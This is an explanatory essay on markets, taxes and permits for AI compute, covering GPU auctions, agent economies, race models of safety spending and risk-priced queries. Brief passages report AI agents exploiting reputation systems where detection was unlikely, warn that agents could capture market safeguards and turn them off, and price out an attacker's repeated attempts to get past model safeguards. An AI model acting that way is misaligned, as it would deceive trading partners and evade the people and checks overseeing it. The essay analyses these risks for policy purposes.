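The companies' stated aims are price discovery, liquidity, the ability to lock in future capacity, and more efficient allocation of chips and energy. They also promise tools to detect manipulation and "ensure fair access for all participants". The announcement does not mention AI safety or what buyers do with the chips. "Fair access" probably means equal treatment of traders rather than help for people who cannot afford to trade, because the phrase appears alongside the promise to detect manipulation.

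The designers hope for some wider benefits. In Upstarts Media's *The Startup And Nobel Prize Winner Building The First GPU Auction Market*, Auctionomics chief executive Silvia Console Battilana suggests that reselling spare capacity and locking in prices could help start-ups and academics. This would help a university that had bought too much compute but do little for one that is always outbid. Milgrom would not describe the unit of compute to be traded, which he called part of the "magic sauce".

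Salmon reported in September 2025 that the companies were hinting at an imminent launch. Hindustan Times' October 2026 survey of compute trading, *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market*, names several other venues but not this one. Another company, Fluence, opened auctions for GPU clusters in August 2026 with more than 6,000 GPUs in 13 countries, according to a press release carried by Fortune (2026). Fluence says the auctions are meant to find the market-clearing price and fill clusters.

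### Two bidders for the same chips

Salmon writes that combinatorial auctions would put every chip to its optimal use and so maximise value, which is right if value means what bidders will pay.

Suppose an advertising company values 1,000 GPU-hours at $3,000. A university values the same hours at $2,500, and its published results would save outsiders another $1,000. With honest bids and no collusion, the auction works as designed and gives the hours to the advertiser, for a total benefit of $3,000. Giving them to the university would have produced $3,500.

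Package bids would not fix this. They let the university describe its needs more precisely, but its bid still reflects its own gain and budget. Knowing that a job has some outside benefit is not enough either, because the size of the benefit matters. If the university's results saved outsiders only $400, the advertiser would be the better choice by $100.

### What academic designs count as welfare

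In *Two-Sided Market Design for Goods with Perishable Utility*, Zang and Andrade (2025) propose a market in which anyone from a data centre to the owner of an idle computer can rent out computing time. The market posts a price for each period, and this price rises with the number of jobs per low-cost provider. Each job goes to the cheapest machine available for long enough to complete it. The machine's owner receives the lower of the posted price and the next-cheapest suitable owner's cost, and so gains nothing by overstating its own cost.

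The matching rule is designed to maximise the number of jobs assigned to a machine. A week of climate modelling and an hour of generating spam each count as one job. At a posted price of $2.40 per GPU-hour, both the advertiser and the university would request the chips, and whichever arrived first would get them. At $2.75, only the advertiser would request them.

The design can also fall short of its own target. Suppose one machine is free for four hours at a cost of $1 an hour, and another for two hours at $3. A two-hour job arrives first and goes to the cheap machine. A four-hour job arrives next, but no machine is free for long enough, so the market makes one match where two were possible. Zang and Andrade prove that their rule always makes at least half the possible matches. They accept the loss because the rule that finds the maximum would tempt owners to understate how long their machines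 are free. They have not yet tested the design on real or simulated demand.

If the posted price in this example is $5, the user with the two-hour job pays $5 an hour and the owner receives $3. Zang and Andrade suggest that the difference could fund the platform. Part of it could also pay for grants to jobs with public benefits, without changing the matching rule.

Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum*, come closer to counting outsiders. They model AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf, as buyers of services with deadlines. A traffic alert, for instance, is worthless once the vehicle has passed. They define social welfare as

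W = value of completed tasks − providers' costs − μ × externalities

where μ sets how heavily the externalities count. Their examples of externalities are energy use and congestion. Neither would help the university, because 1,000 hours on the same chips use about the same electricity and cause about the same congestion whoever rents them. For the university to win, the formula would have to include its outside benefit, as an external cost of −$1,000, and μ would have to be above 0.5.

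The externality term also has little influence on the market. The mechanism maximises value to the bidders and leaves costs and externalities to a planner. In the simulations, costs are zero and the externality penalty applies only to use above capacity. The definition of welfare, the rule that picks winners and the measure used in the evaluation all differ here, so anyone judging such a design should check each one separately.

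The market's operator could apply safety rules as hard limits. It can set a service's capacity to zero if the provider falls below a trust threshold or the service is in a forbidden jurisdiction. A limit shared by two services can make the best allocation harder to find, while separate limits on each service do not. An overlap in services' dependencies has the same mathematical effect as a shared limit, and in the simulations a single overlap made the simple allocation rule miss the best outcome in 14.7 percent of busy rounds. A regulator who wants a joint cap across providers may do better to divide it into separate caps, although Lovén and colleagues note that this reduces how much work the market can accept.

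### Proposals for economies of AI agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) go further and suggest building social goals into markets where AI agents trade with one another. They are concerned that many limited agents, by trading services, could together reach human-level general intelligence without anyone noticing. They propose a partly closed market that rewards agents for more than making a profit.

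Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careless agents could drive careful ones out of the market. One suggested remedy is to make an agent's rewards depend on whether it follows written principles or passes checks on how it did the work. Another is a safety certificate that lets an agent charge more.

Whether the certificate works depends on who benefits from the checks. Suppose they cost an agent's owner 5 cents per task, save the buyer 2 cents and save strangers 10 cents. Buyers who trust the certificate will pay up to 2 cents extra, so the owner loses at least 3 cents per task by running the checks, even though they leave everyone together 7 cents better off. If the checks saved the buyer 6 cents, the certificate alone would be enough. The certificate helps buyers recognise a safe agent, but it doesn't pay the owner for the benefit to strangers, which remains an externality.

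Tomašev and colleagues propose taxing externalities. In their main example, agents share a database, and an agent that fills it with repetitive material makes searches slower and less accurate for the others. The market would charge a fee for each entry based on its similarity to existing entries, so an entry that was 95 percent redundant would cost a lot. They also suggest a tiny tax on every interaction to discourage spam.

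The database fee protects other traders, who take part in the market and can complain, but it does nothing for outsiders. It could also penalise useful work, since a second evaluator's confirmation of a safety test would look almost entirely redundant. Tomašev and colleagues accept that redundancy is sometimes desirable and that each setting would need its own measure of the value of information.

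*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, gives more attention to fairness. It suggests giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which their agents would spend on compute, datasets or priority in a queue. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. An allocation passes his "envy test" if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own.

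Equal budgets would stop the advertiser from winning just because it is richer. But the university's agent would still bid for what the university wants, and the outsiders who would use its results would have no say. Tomašev and colleagues point out that people without agents would have no say at all. A fair allocation may also produce less total benefit than the best unfair one, a loss economists call the price of fairness.

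"Mission economies", another idea in *Virtual Agent Economies*, would direct agents' trading towards a public goal such as slowing climate change. This could favour the university directly if its research fell within the mission. But the market would be as open to gaming as any other scheme that pays for measured progress. Critics of mission-based policy, whose objections the paper reviews, also warn that governments tend to pick favoured industries and that progress on one goal can damage another.

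### What researchers have tested

The most direct evidence on equal budgets comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which AI agents with $100 each haggled over 69 employees' belongings. The company ran the market four times in parallel, and in two of the runs it randomly gave each person either a strong model (Claude Opus 4.5) or a weaker one (Claude Haiku 4.5).

With equal money, Opus got better deals than Haiku. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. People rated the two models' deals as about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where the midpoint, 4, meant fair.

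The participants were volunteers from one company, and the deals in the mixed runs were never carried out. Haggling also gives a skilled agent more room to gain an advantage than a sealed auction would, so the gap might be smaller in the market that Tomašev and colleagues have in mind. They did foresee the problem, though, and a designer who promises equal access should probably equalise the quality of the agents as well as the budgets.

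*LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025) tested a tax on externalities in a simulated village economy where households chose between farming and fishing. Without the tax, the economy collapsed into a single activity. When the tax charged households a quarter of the social cost, both activities survived. The researchers could build the social cost into the model, but the designers of a real compute market would have to estimate it.

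Other experiments have tested ways to make agents keep their promises. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, put 18 copies of the language model DeepSeek-V3 in a barter market. Each agent could produce only one of three goods and benefited only from the other two. An agent could also accept a trade and take the goods without delivering anything in return.

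Ng and Shen compared eight arrangements, including public reputation scores, binding contracts and sanctions, while adding more hostile agents. Mediation did best. It let agents hand a trade to a neutral part of the software, which carried it out under rules the agents had voted on. The most effective attack reduced honest agents' gains by 13.3 percent without collapsing the market. The result shows that a market can protect its members from one another. But these gains belong entirely to the traders, so a market that harms other people, such as one in stolen passwords, could score just as well.

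Reputation looks like a weaker safeguard. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) reports that agents in a simulated online shop exploited weaknesses in the reputation system without being told to, mostly where detection was least likely. Outside enforcement changed how they reasoned about cheating. According to the paper, this approach should extend to other markets with verifiable outcomes and enforceable penalties. Much of what safety buyers care about does not meet those conditions.

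Results like these can depend on details of the simulation. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) describes a case study in which an apparently strong benefit from protective rules came largely from the software and instructions around the agents. Giving sellers stronger incentives did not consistently raise their profits, a sign that the simulated sellers were not responding to money as real ones would. In simpler tests with scripted sellers, the rules created value only if sellers could destroy it. Otherwise the rules could only move money between buyers and sellers or reduce total value.

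Most of the DeepMind proposals are less developed. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge in *Distributional AGI Safety* that many of the measures are not yet fully developed in practice. In *Virtual Agent Economies* they call for supervised pilots on narrow problems, such as running a university campus's energy grid, before anyone attempts something larger.

### The case for a neutral exchange

An exchange could ignore social goals and leave them to funders and governments. In the example of the advertiser and the university, suppose the winner pays the lowest amount it could have bid and still won, and someone wants the university to get the chips.

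| Arrangement | Winner | Winner's own payment | Seller receives | Total benefit, including outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | Advertiser | $2,500 | $2,500 | $3,000 |
| Exchange counts the university's bid as $1,000 higher | University | $2,000 | $2,000 | $3,500 |
| Foundation gives the university $1,000 if it runs the job | University | $2,000 | $3,000 | $3,500 |
| Exchange counts both bids as $1,000 higher | Advertiser | $2,500 | $2,500 | $3,000 |

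The foundation's grant achieves as much as the bidding credit without changing the auction. It also makes the cost visible, because the foundation pays for the benefit it wants. The credit instead takes $500 from the seller, who may respond by selling elsewhere. The last row shows what happens if the advertiser persuades the exchange that its own work is also in the public interest.

Funders are also likely to judge such claims better than an exchange, which has only the bids to go on. A research foundation can read the university's proposal and check afterwards whether it published the results. Giving the exchange this job would also concentrate power in whoever runs it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful interests, or the AI agents themselves, could capture the central machinery of an agent market and turn its safeguards off or use them as weapons.

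Traders can also leave an exchange if they dislike its social rules. OneChronos's chief executive, Kelly Littlepage, likes to quote Milgrom's remark that "the best auction is the one that people use". Buyers can still call a cloud provider directly or, as Hindustan Times describes, go through informal brokers on WhatsApp and Telegram. A rule that applies on only one venue may therefore move the unwanted business without reducing it.

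Taxes can fund grants without charging each buyer for the harm it does. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses taxes that address externalities indirectly, by raising public revenue. Taxes on compute could also change buyers' behavior.

A market designed for easy resale can undermine grants. The university in the table pays $2,000 for chips worth $2,500 to it, but the advertiser would pay up to $3,000 for them. If the university could keep the grant and resell the hours, it would, and the outsiders would get nothing. The foundation should therefore pay only on proof that the job ran.

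A compute market can be neutral about what buyers do with the chips without tolerating abuse of the market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which two AI-run firms made the same two products at different costs. The firms could not communicate, yet in all 10 reported runs each came to dominate the product it could make more cheaply. Some of this specialisation is efficient, but a firm without a rival can raise its price, and bids in such a market become a poor guide even to private value.

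Grants are also much better at encouraging benefits than at preventing harm. If the advertiser's job would impose $4,000 of losses on strangers, a grant that helps the university outbid the advertiser prevents that harm only until the next auction. Stopping the job requires a tax or ban that applies wherever the advertiser buys compute. An exchange with no social aims can still make such rules enforceable by recording who ends up using the chips and binding later buyers to the conditions of sale.

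## Taxing or subsidising compute to raise safety

A tax can make a harmful job unprofitable on every exchange at once. If the government charged $3 million for the training run that earns its developer $2 million and costs strangers $3 million in fraud, the run would lose money and the developer would drop it. If the fraud came to only $1 million, the developer would pay a $1 million tax and go ahead, and society would still gain overall. Economists call this a corrective or Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who set out the argument in 1920. The right rate is the *marginal external cost*, the harm that one more unit of the activity does to outsiders.

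A flat tax on GPU-hours charges every job the same rate, whatever the job does. In the earlier example, the advertiser would pay up to $3.00 an hour and the university up to $2.50. If the advertiser's job is the harmful one, a flat tax high enough to stop it would also stop the university's job.

The correct tax rate could even be negative. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, points out that chip makers and developers learn from experience, and later users benefit from cheaper chips without paying for that learning. Pigou's rule implies a subsidy in this case. The argument is plausible for making chips, but it does not show how much harm a particular model will do.

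Developers use the same chips to make a model more powerful and to make it safer, so a tax on GPU-hours raises the cost of both.

### What a higher price does in a race

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, work out when the tax helps. Each developer buys compute at a price *r* and divides it between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s):

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

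Performance is *p*, and *s* is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so an *s* of 4 means 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance. A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β measure how fast results grow with compute. θ describes how much harder safety becomes as the system becomes more powerful. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the developer adds safety compute. θ can be negative where only safe products perform well in the market, as with self-driving cars.

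The developers race for a prize worth 1, and each one's chance of winning, *q*, is its share of total performance. Two equal developers have a 50 percent chance each. If one doubles its performance, its chance rises to 67 percent. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause the disaster, so two developers at 80 percent have only a 64 percent chance of both being safe. A disaster destroys the prize and costs every developer an amount *d*. With σ as the chance that nobody causes one, each developer maximises

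σq − (1 − σ)d − r(X_s + X_p)

When the developers are identical, a higher price of compute raises safety if θ is greater than α/β and lowers it if θ is smaller. (The paper's introduction words this condition the other way round, but its equations support this version.) Substituting the first formula into the second gives

s = (A/B^θ) × X_s^α × X_p^(−θβ)

so multiplying both uses of compute by *c* multiplies the odds of safety by c^(α − θβ).

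Suppose α and β are both 0.5, the odds are 4 to 1, and a tax makes the developer halve its compute without changing the split between safety and performance. Halving the safety compute cuts the odds by 29 percent. Halving the performance compute produces a weaker system that is easier to make safe, which raises the odds by 68 percent if θ is 1.5 but by only 19 percent if θ is 0.5.

| θ | Chance that one developer is safe, before → after | Chance that two such developers are both safe, before → after |
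|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% → 77% | 64% → 59% |
| 1 | 80% → 80% | 64% → 64% |
| 1.5 | 80% → 83% | 64% → 68% |

Real developers would also change the split. In the model, they move compute towards safety when the odds worsen and away from it when the odds improve, so the changes would be smaller than those in the table but in the same direction.

Jensen and colleagues assume values for θ rather than estimating it. Most of the experiments they cite concern β, and show that performance grows with compute roughly as the formula requires. They found much less research on α, though scores on some safety benchmarks followed a similar pattern. To estimate θ, a researcher could train increasingly powerful models with the same safety budget and record how quickly the odds of safe behaviour fall. An estimate based on how often models give rude or false answers might still be wrong for how often they help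 with biological weapons. Without a credible estimate of θ, a government that taxes compute to raise safety cannot know whether the tax raises or lowers it.

### Subsidising one developer

A government or cloud provider could also charge developers different prices. In the model, if compute becomes cheap enough for only one developer, the chance of avoiding disaster approaches 100 percent. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it can spend its compute on safety instead of racing. This result assumes that the prize is fixed. A developer that wanted a powerful system as soon as possible, even without rivals, would keep spending on performance. The policy would also leave one company in control of the technology, a drawback that the model leaves out.

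Smaller subsidies can backfire. Jensen and colleagues examined cases in which the subsidised developer pays half the normal price and one developer is twice as productive as the other. When θ is high, helping the leader is better than helping the laggard, because a longer lead puts the leader under less pressure, while a stronger laggard makes the race closer. At the highest values of θ they tried, helping neither was best. When θ is low and either developer can cause a disaster, helping the laggard is better than helping the leader, because a wider gap would push the laggard to cut corners on safety.

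A compute discount for the more careful developer can fail to improve overall safety because of how its rival responds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the careful developer has a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster and its rival has an 80 percent chance, so the chance that both avoid it is 72 percent. The discount raises the careful developer to 92 percent, but the rival shifts chips from safety to performance to keep up and falls to 75 percent, which lowers the joint chance to 69 percent. If the rival had received the discount instead, it might have felt less pressure and risen to 83 percent, while the careful developer slipped only to 89 percent. The joint chance would then have been 74 percent.

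The careful developer here is one that expects to lose more in a disaster. Jensen and colleagues also consider a developer that is careful because it thinks safety is hard to achieve. If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, and the rival believes that safety takes almost no effort, subsidising the careful developer is better. If their beliefs differ less, subsidising the rival can be better.

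These claims rest on solving the model for many combinations of values, which is weaker than a proof. The model also has a single round and a fixed set of developers, and a developer that cared only about safety would behave differently. Even so, the results give reason for caution about taxing compute in one country alone. Foreign developers would gain a price advantage much like a subsidy, and domestic ones might compromise on safety to keep up.

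*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's summary of the paper, concludes that changing prices is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and that a discount for passing a safety audit is probably much better. Suppose a developer rents $100 million of compute. A 10 percent discount saves it $10 million however it uses the chips. If the discount depends on passing an audit, the developer has reason to spend up to $10 million on passing. How much this improves safety depends on whether the audit can distinguish a safe system from one that only performs well in the audit.

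### When the developer and the regulator disagree about risk

A government could avoid the problem of θ by taxing the harm itself, or by making developers pay damages for it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) explain in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* why this can fail when nobody is sure how harmful a product will be. In their model, a developer sells an AI product over two periods and can test it on a limited number of users in the first. The developer usually expects less harm to outsiders than the regulator does.

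In a hypothetical example, a product would earn $100 million and cause either $50 million or $175 million of harm to outsiders. The regulator thinks there is a 20 percent chance of the lower figure and so expects $150 million of harm. The developer puts that chance at 80 percent and expects $75 million.

| What the developer must pay | What it expects to gain from immediate release | Its decision |
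|---|---|---|
| The actual harm, afterwards | $25 million | Release |
| The regulator's estimate, in advance | −$50 million | Do not release yet |
| The actual harm, but no more than its $100 million revenue, if it shares the regulator's beliefs | $10 million | Release |

In the first row, liability fails because the developer doesn't expect to pay much. In the last row, which is a version of the judgment-proof problem, even a realistic developer releases the product.

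The advance tax prevents the premature release but can lead to too much testing. Suppose a large test would cost $20 million, including the regulator's estimate of harm during the test, and would certainly reveal the true harm. A small test would cost $4 million and have a 50 percent chance of revealing it. If the harm turns out to be $50 million, releasing the product later is worth $50 million. The regulator expects the large test to lose $10 million and the small test to gain $1 million. The developer considers this outcome more likely than the regulator does, and expects to gain $20 million from the large test and $16 million from the small one, so it chooses the large test.

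In one version of Guerreiro and colleagues' formula, a developer that expects twice the benefit for a given cost wants a test four times as large, up to the size at which the test is certain to be informative. A regulator could correct for this by charging optimistic developers more, but then developers would pretend to be pessimistic. A single rate for everyone, based on average beliefs, would be wrong for most developers.

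Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first either approves the product for general release or sets a maximum number of test users. After a test, it approves or withdraws the product. In the example, the regulator would allow only the small test and approve release only if the test showed the lower level of harm. The rule works in their model because the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. It also works when the developer cannot pay for all the damage.

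Similar arrangements exist in finance and transport. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority set up a programme in 2015 for testing financial products on limited groups of customers, and more than 50 financial regulators have since adopted the approach. Several governments also confine trials of self-driving cars to particular areas.

The result depends on some strong assumptions. Guerreiro and colleagues define the best outcome by society's beliefs, which the regulator shares, so if those beliefs overstate or understate the danger, the regulator would block useful products or approve dangerous ones. They also assume that withdrawing a product stops its harm. That is reasonable for a chatbot on a company's own servers, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and a disaster could happen during the test.

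Their argument is against taxes charged at a constant rate per user. A tax that took all the revenue of any developer that exceeded the test limit would work equally well, but it would in effect be a fine for breaking the limit.

### What the current proposals would tax

Many proposed AI taxes have little to do with making models safer. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) groups the options into taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and their products, and automation, along with broader reforms such as a wealth tax. Their stated aims include raising revenue, making data centres pay for the costs they impose on communities, discouraging layoffs and speculative investment, and limiting concentrations of power.

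The proposals closest to Pigou's idea would tax electricity. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants to tax data centres' energy use, partly to offset rising household bills (Jacobs, *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*). In the House of Representatives, the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* would also tax data centres' electricity. Virginia's legislators have already approved such a tax, which *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* describes as apparently the first in the US tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Utilities already meter electricity, so the tax base is easy to measure. However, the tax rate would be the same whether a clinic or a fraudster was using the chips.

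Ohio deals with a narrower harm. When a utility builds capacity for a data centre that then uses less than expected, other customers may have to cover the cost. The state's utility regulator now makes large data centres pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they contract for, for up to 12 years. A data centre that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40 pays for 85. Under a tax on electricity use, it would pay nothing for the 60 megawatts it left unused.

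Other proposals mainly aim to raise money. Senator Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate Finance Committee in 2027, has drafted a tax on the gross receipts of data-centre services, according to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026). A Senate Finance Committee white paper (2026) says the revenue would support workers and communities. Senator Bernie Sanders would take half the stock of large AI companies and pay the public a dividend, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026). The government would also gain votes and board seats, which it could use to demand more safety, but careful companies would hand over the same share of their stock as reckless ones. The British Treasury is studying taxes on owning or operating AI systems in case revenue from wage taxes falls, but has not made a decision, according to Okaz's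 *هل تدفع الروبوتات الضرائب؟*.

Some supporters of a compute tax want to slow automation and protect jobs. The economist Simon Johnson has backed the tax for this reason, in a remark that the Cato Institute (2026) quotes to dispute its premise. Al-Eqtisadiah's *ضريبة الحوسبة".. هل تدفع التكنولوجيا الثمن العادل للوظائف؟* reports another motive, which is to slow AI development for safety, much as pollution taxes limit environmental damage. Jensen and colleagues test this safety argument with their model, in which the comparison with pollution holds only if θ is high enough.

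The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* argues that slowing AI and raising money also conflict, because a tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves little to tax. Suppose customers use 100 million GPU-hours a month, and each dollar of tax per GPU-hour reduces that by 20 million. A tax of $0.50 and a tax of $4.50 would each raise $45 million, but the first would cut use by 10 percent and the second by 90 percent. Policymakers therefore can't tell from revenue whether a tax has achieved its other aims.

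Economists also disagree about whether a compute tax is worth having. UDN's *從另類變主流 算力課稅將成美國選戰新訴求* reports that Anton Korinek thinks it could slow AI down and raise money, though not much at current levels of spending. Pascual Restrepo objects that it would make drug discovery and weather forecasting more expensive and might drive the industry abroad.

Governments also subsidise compute through tax breaks. Ramzanali reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, though not all of that was for AI. One break, bonus depreciation, lets a company deduct the cost of equipment early. The *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, which a senator introduced in July, would end it for AI data centres and make their operators report electricity and water use. Senator Mark Warner has also proposed ending this break, which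 would raise $29.9 billion over ten years according to an estimate cited by Akin. Ending a subsidy raises the price of compute much as a tax does, so its effect on safety is just as uncertain.

A very small tax could help safety without anyone knowing θ, if the government spent the revenue on oversight. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* reports that Congress allowed up to $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models. A tax of one cent per GPU-hour on about 114,000 chips running all year would raise that amount and add less than half a percent to an hourly rent of $2.50. Tobacco companies already pay fees towards their own regulation. The law would have to reserve the money for oversight, or legislators could spend it on something else.

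### Taxing chips, tokens and dangerous requests

Governments can also tax compute at different points in the supply chain. The US government charges a 15 percent fee on sales of certain AI chips to China, and IPS Journal's *Why we should tax AI* offers this fee as a model for taxing AI's inputs. A buyer pays a chip tax once, so the tax discourages buying chips but gives the owner no reason to favour safe uses over dangerous ones.

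A token tax would apply to sales of AI use. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, recommend a surcharge at the point of sale, partly because it would raise revenue in the country where people use a model, even if the servers are elsewhere. They intend it to address economic risks such as a shrinking tax base, which they distinguish from the dangers of powerful models.

Providers already count tokens for billing, but a token is an awkward unit to tax. National Law Review's *Will Businesses be Taxed for Using AI?* points out that a less efficient model can use far more tokens for the same task, and so would incur more tax. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* quotes the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin's objection that the unit is hard to define. A provider might, for example, redesign its model to pack more text into each token.

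A flat token tax could also discourage safety checks. Suppose a company uses one AI agent to write software and a second to read everything the first produces and look for sabotage. If both process a million tokens, the check doubles the company's token tax. An exemption for monitoring would fix that, but companies would then have reason to label other work as monitoring.

A token tax would affect the race between developers differently from a compute tax. It would reduce what the winner can earn, and so shrink the prize in Jensen and colleagues' model. Compute would become more expensive relative to the prize, with the same uncertain effect as before, but the developer's own loss from a disaster would also become larger relative to the prize, which would favour caution.

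The "Risk Tokens" proposal would charge more for dangerous requests. The provider's software would rate each request and answer for danger, so a question about making a toxin would cost much more than an ordinary question about proteins. The price would rise steeply if the user kept trying. A more ambitious version would look for signs of danger in the model's internal activity, which might reveal risks that are not clear from the wording of a request.

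Suppose an attacker needs 200 attempts to get past a model's safeguards. At one cent each, the attempts cost $2. If the price starts at one cent and rises 5 percent with each attempt, they cost about $3,460. Unusual spending would also draw attention to the account. But an attacker who opened 20 accounts and made ten attempts from each would pay only about $2.50, so the scheme needs reliable identity checks.

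Setting the price is also difficult. If an answer has a one-in-a-million chance of enabling an attack that does $10 billion of damage, the corrective charge is $10,000. A vaccine researcher asking the same question might pose almost no risk but be unable to pay that much, while a well-funded attacker could. To address this, the proposal would give researchers allowances or grants. But a provider that can identify trustworthy researchers could just answer them and refuse everyone else. Surcharges make more sense for requests that are only slightly risky, where refusing would block a lot of useful work.

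If the provider kept the surcharge, it would earn more from suspicious requests than from ordinary ones and would have less reason to turn suspicious customers away. Paying the surcharge into a public fund would remove that incentive, but the provider would then have a reason to rate suspicious requests as safe, because high surcharges drive away customers, so an outside auditor would have to check the ratings. Even then, anyone who ran a downloaded model on rented chips would avoid the surcharge.

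## Issuing permits, charging fees per training run and reserving compute

Surcharges on requests apply only after a developer has built its model. Other proposals apply earlier, to the compute that developers use for training. A government can sell a limited number of permits, charge a fee for each training run, or make developers set aside some of their chips for safety work.

### Permits with a risk weight

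*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, February 2026) proposes a permit market for AI training runs, modelled on the European Union's carbon market. A regulator would use compute thresholds and other signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes. It would cap the total compute for those runs in a given period and auction permits up to the cap. A risk weight based on independent evaluations would raise or lower the number of permits each developer needs. Developers could trade permits. Random audits and escalating penalties are meant to make cheating cost more than complying.

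Suppose a run needs five permits at $10 million each.

| Risk weight | Permits needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | $40 million |
| 1 | 5 | $50 million |
| 1.5 | 7.5 | $75 million |

A good evaluation result is worth $35 million more to a developer than a bad one, whether earned or gamed. If better safeguards cost $30 million and gaming the evaluation costs $5 million, the developer nets $5 million by improving safeguards and $30 million by gaming. If audits catch one case of gaming in ten, the penalty must exceed $250 million for improving safeguards to be more profitable on average.

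Risk weights can also loosen the cap. A hundred permits cover 20 of these runs at a weight of 1, but 25 at a weight of 0.8. If evaluators become more lenient, total training compute can rise by a quarter without the regulator issuing more permits.

Timing is also difficult because a developer needs its permits before training starts, when evaluators cannot yet test the model. They have to judge the developer's safeguards and its earlier models instead. A refundable deposit could address this problem. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) mentions a version in which developers get their money back with interest if the model has caused no safety problems after a set period. But that rewards the absence of visible problems, and some harms take years to appear.

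Selling 100 permits at $10 million each would raise $1 billion, which Christoph would spend on auditors, evaluation facilities and safety-related public goods in countries that lack them. Larsen and colleagues would instead auction permits to build chips and robots, and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) treats their plan as equivalent to a tax on capital combined with a basic income, and notes that owners would find it harder to evade than an ordinary tax because they pay before they build. If permits simply go to the highest bidder, a careful developer pays as much as a careless one.

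### Lessons from carbon markets and banks

When the EU carbon market opened in 2005, governments issued too many permits, and by 2007 the price had fallen almost to zero. Regulators later tightened the cap, and Christoph reports that emissions covered by the market have fallen by roughly 47 percent. Some of that fall came from recession and from subsidies for wind and solar power. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin estimated in 2020 that the market cut total EU emissions by about 3.8 percent between 2008 and 2016, even though permit prices were low for most of that period. So a flawed permit market can still cut emissions, though the 47 percent figure overstates its effect.

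A price crash would do more damage to risk-weighted permits, because it would also remove the reward for safety. In the example, the gap between the best and worst weights is worth 3.5 times the price of a permit. If a permit sells for $10 million, the gap is worth $35 million, but at $100,000 it is worth only $350,000, which might not cover the cost of a thorough evaluation. The regulator could prevent this by refusing to sell permits below a minimum price.

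Christoph's comparison with bank regulation is closer than the one with the carbon market. The carbon market has no equivalent of the risk weight, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, and the amount depends on how risky each loan is. Under an 8 percent requirement, $100 million of loans needs $8 million of capital at a risk weight of 100 percent and $4 million at 50 percent. Regulators have allowed many large banks to estimate the risk with their own models. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig found that German banks using such models systematically underreported risk, and underreported it more when they had more to gain.

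Christoph concludes from carbon markets and banking that imperfect pricing is better than none. The German evidence suggests that whether this holds depends on who estimates the risk. Independent evaluators should estimate it better than a bank's own model does, provided developers cannot choose a lenient evaluator. But AI catastrophes are too rare for anyone to check a risk weight against actual outcomes, as researchers can with loan defaults.

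### What a compute cap misses

Christoph acknowledges that developers might split their work to stay below the threshold. Suppose runs above 100 units of compute need permits. A developer that wants to use 150 could train a model with 75, save it, and have a subsidiary continue with another 75. A rule that counts all the compute behind a model, including its earlier versions, would stop this only if regulators can trace the compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists possible tools, including reports from cloud providers, an international chip registry and physical limits on connecting chips.

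Chips in home computers are harder to trace. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* discusses whether someone could eventually gather enough of them to matter. It says that if consumer production doubled, the Larsen plan would extend the permit system to these chips, redesign them so that they cannot train AI, or both.

Better algorithms weaken a compute cap even if everyone obeys it. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* points out that engineers can make models more capable without using more compute. If training methods become twice as efficient every year, 100 units of compute in the third year achieve what would have taken 400 in the first. To keep the limit on capability constant, the regulator would have to halve the cap each year, and it would need to know about efficiency gains that developers keep secret.

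A permit price also gives developers a reason to find those gains. Bornstein and Bedi consider this a benefit. They argue that US export controls restricted access to the best chips and so pushed the Chinese developer DeepSeek to find cheaper ways of building and running models. But these gains are a problem for a regulator trying to limit dangerous capabilities.

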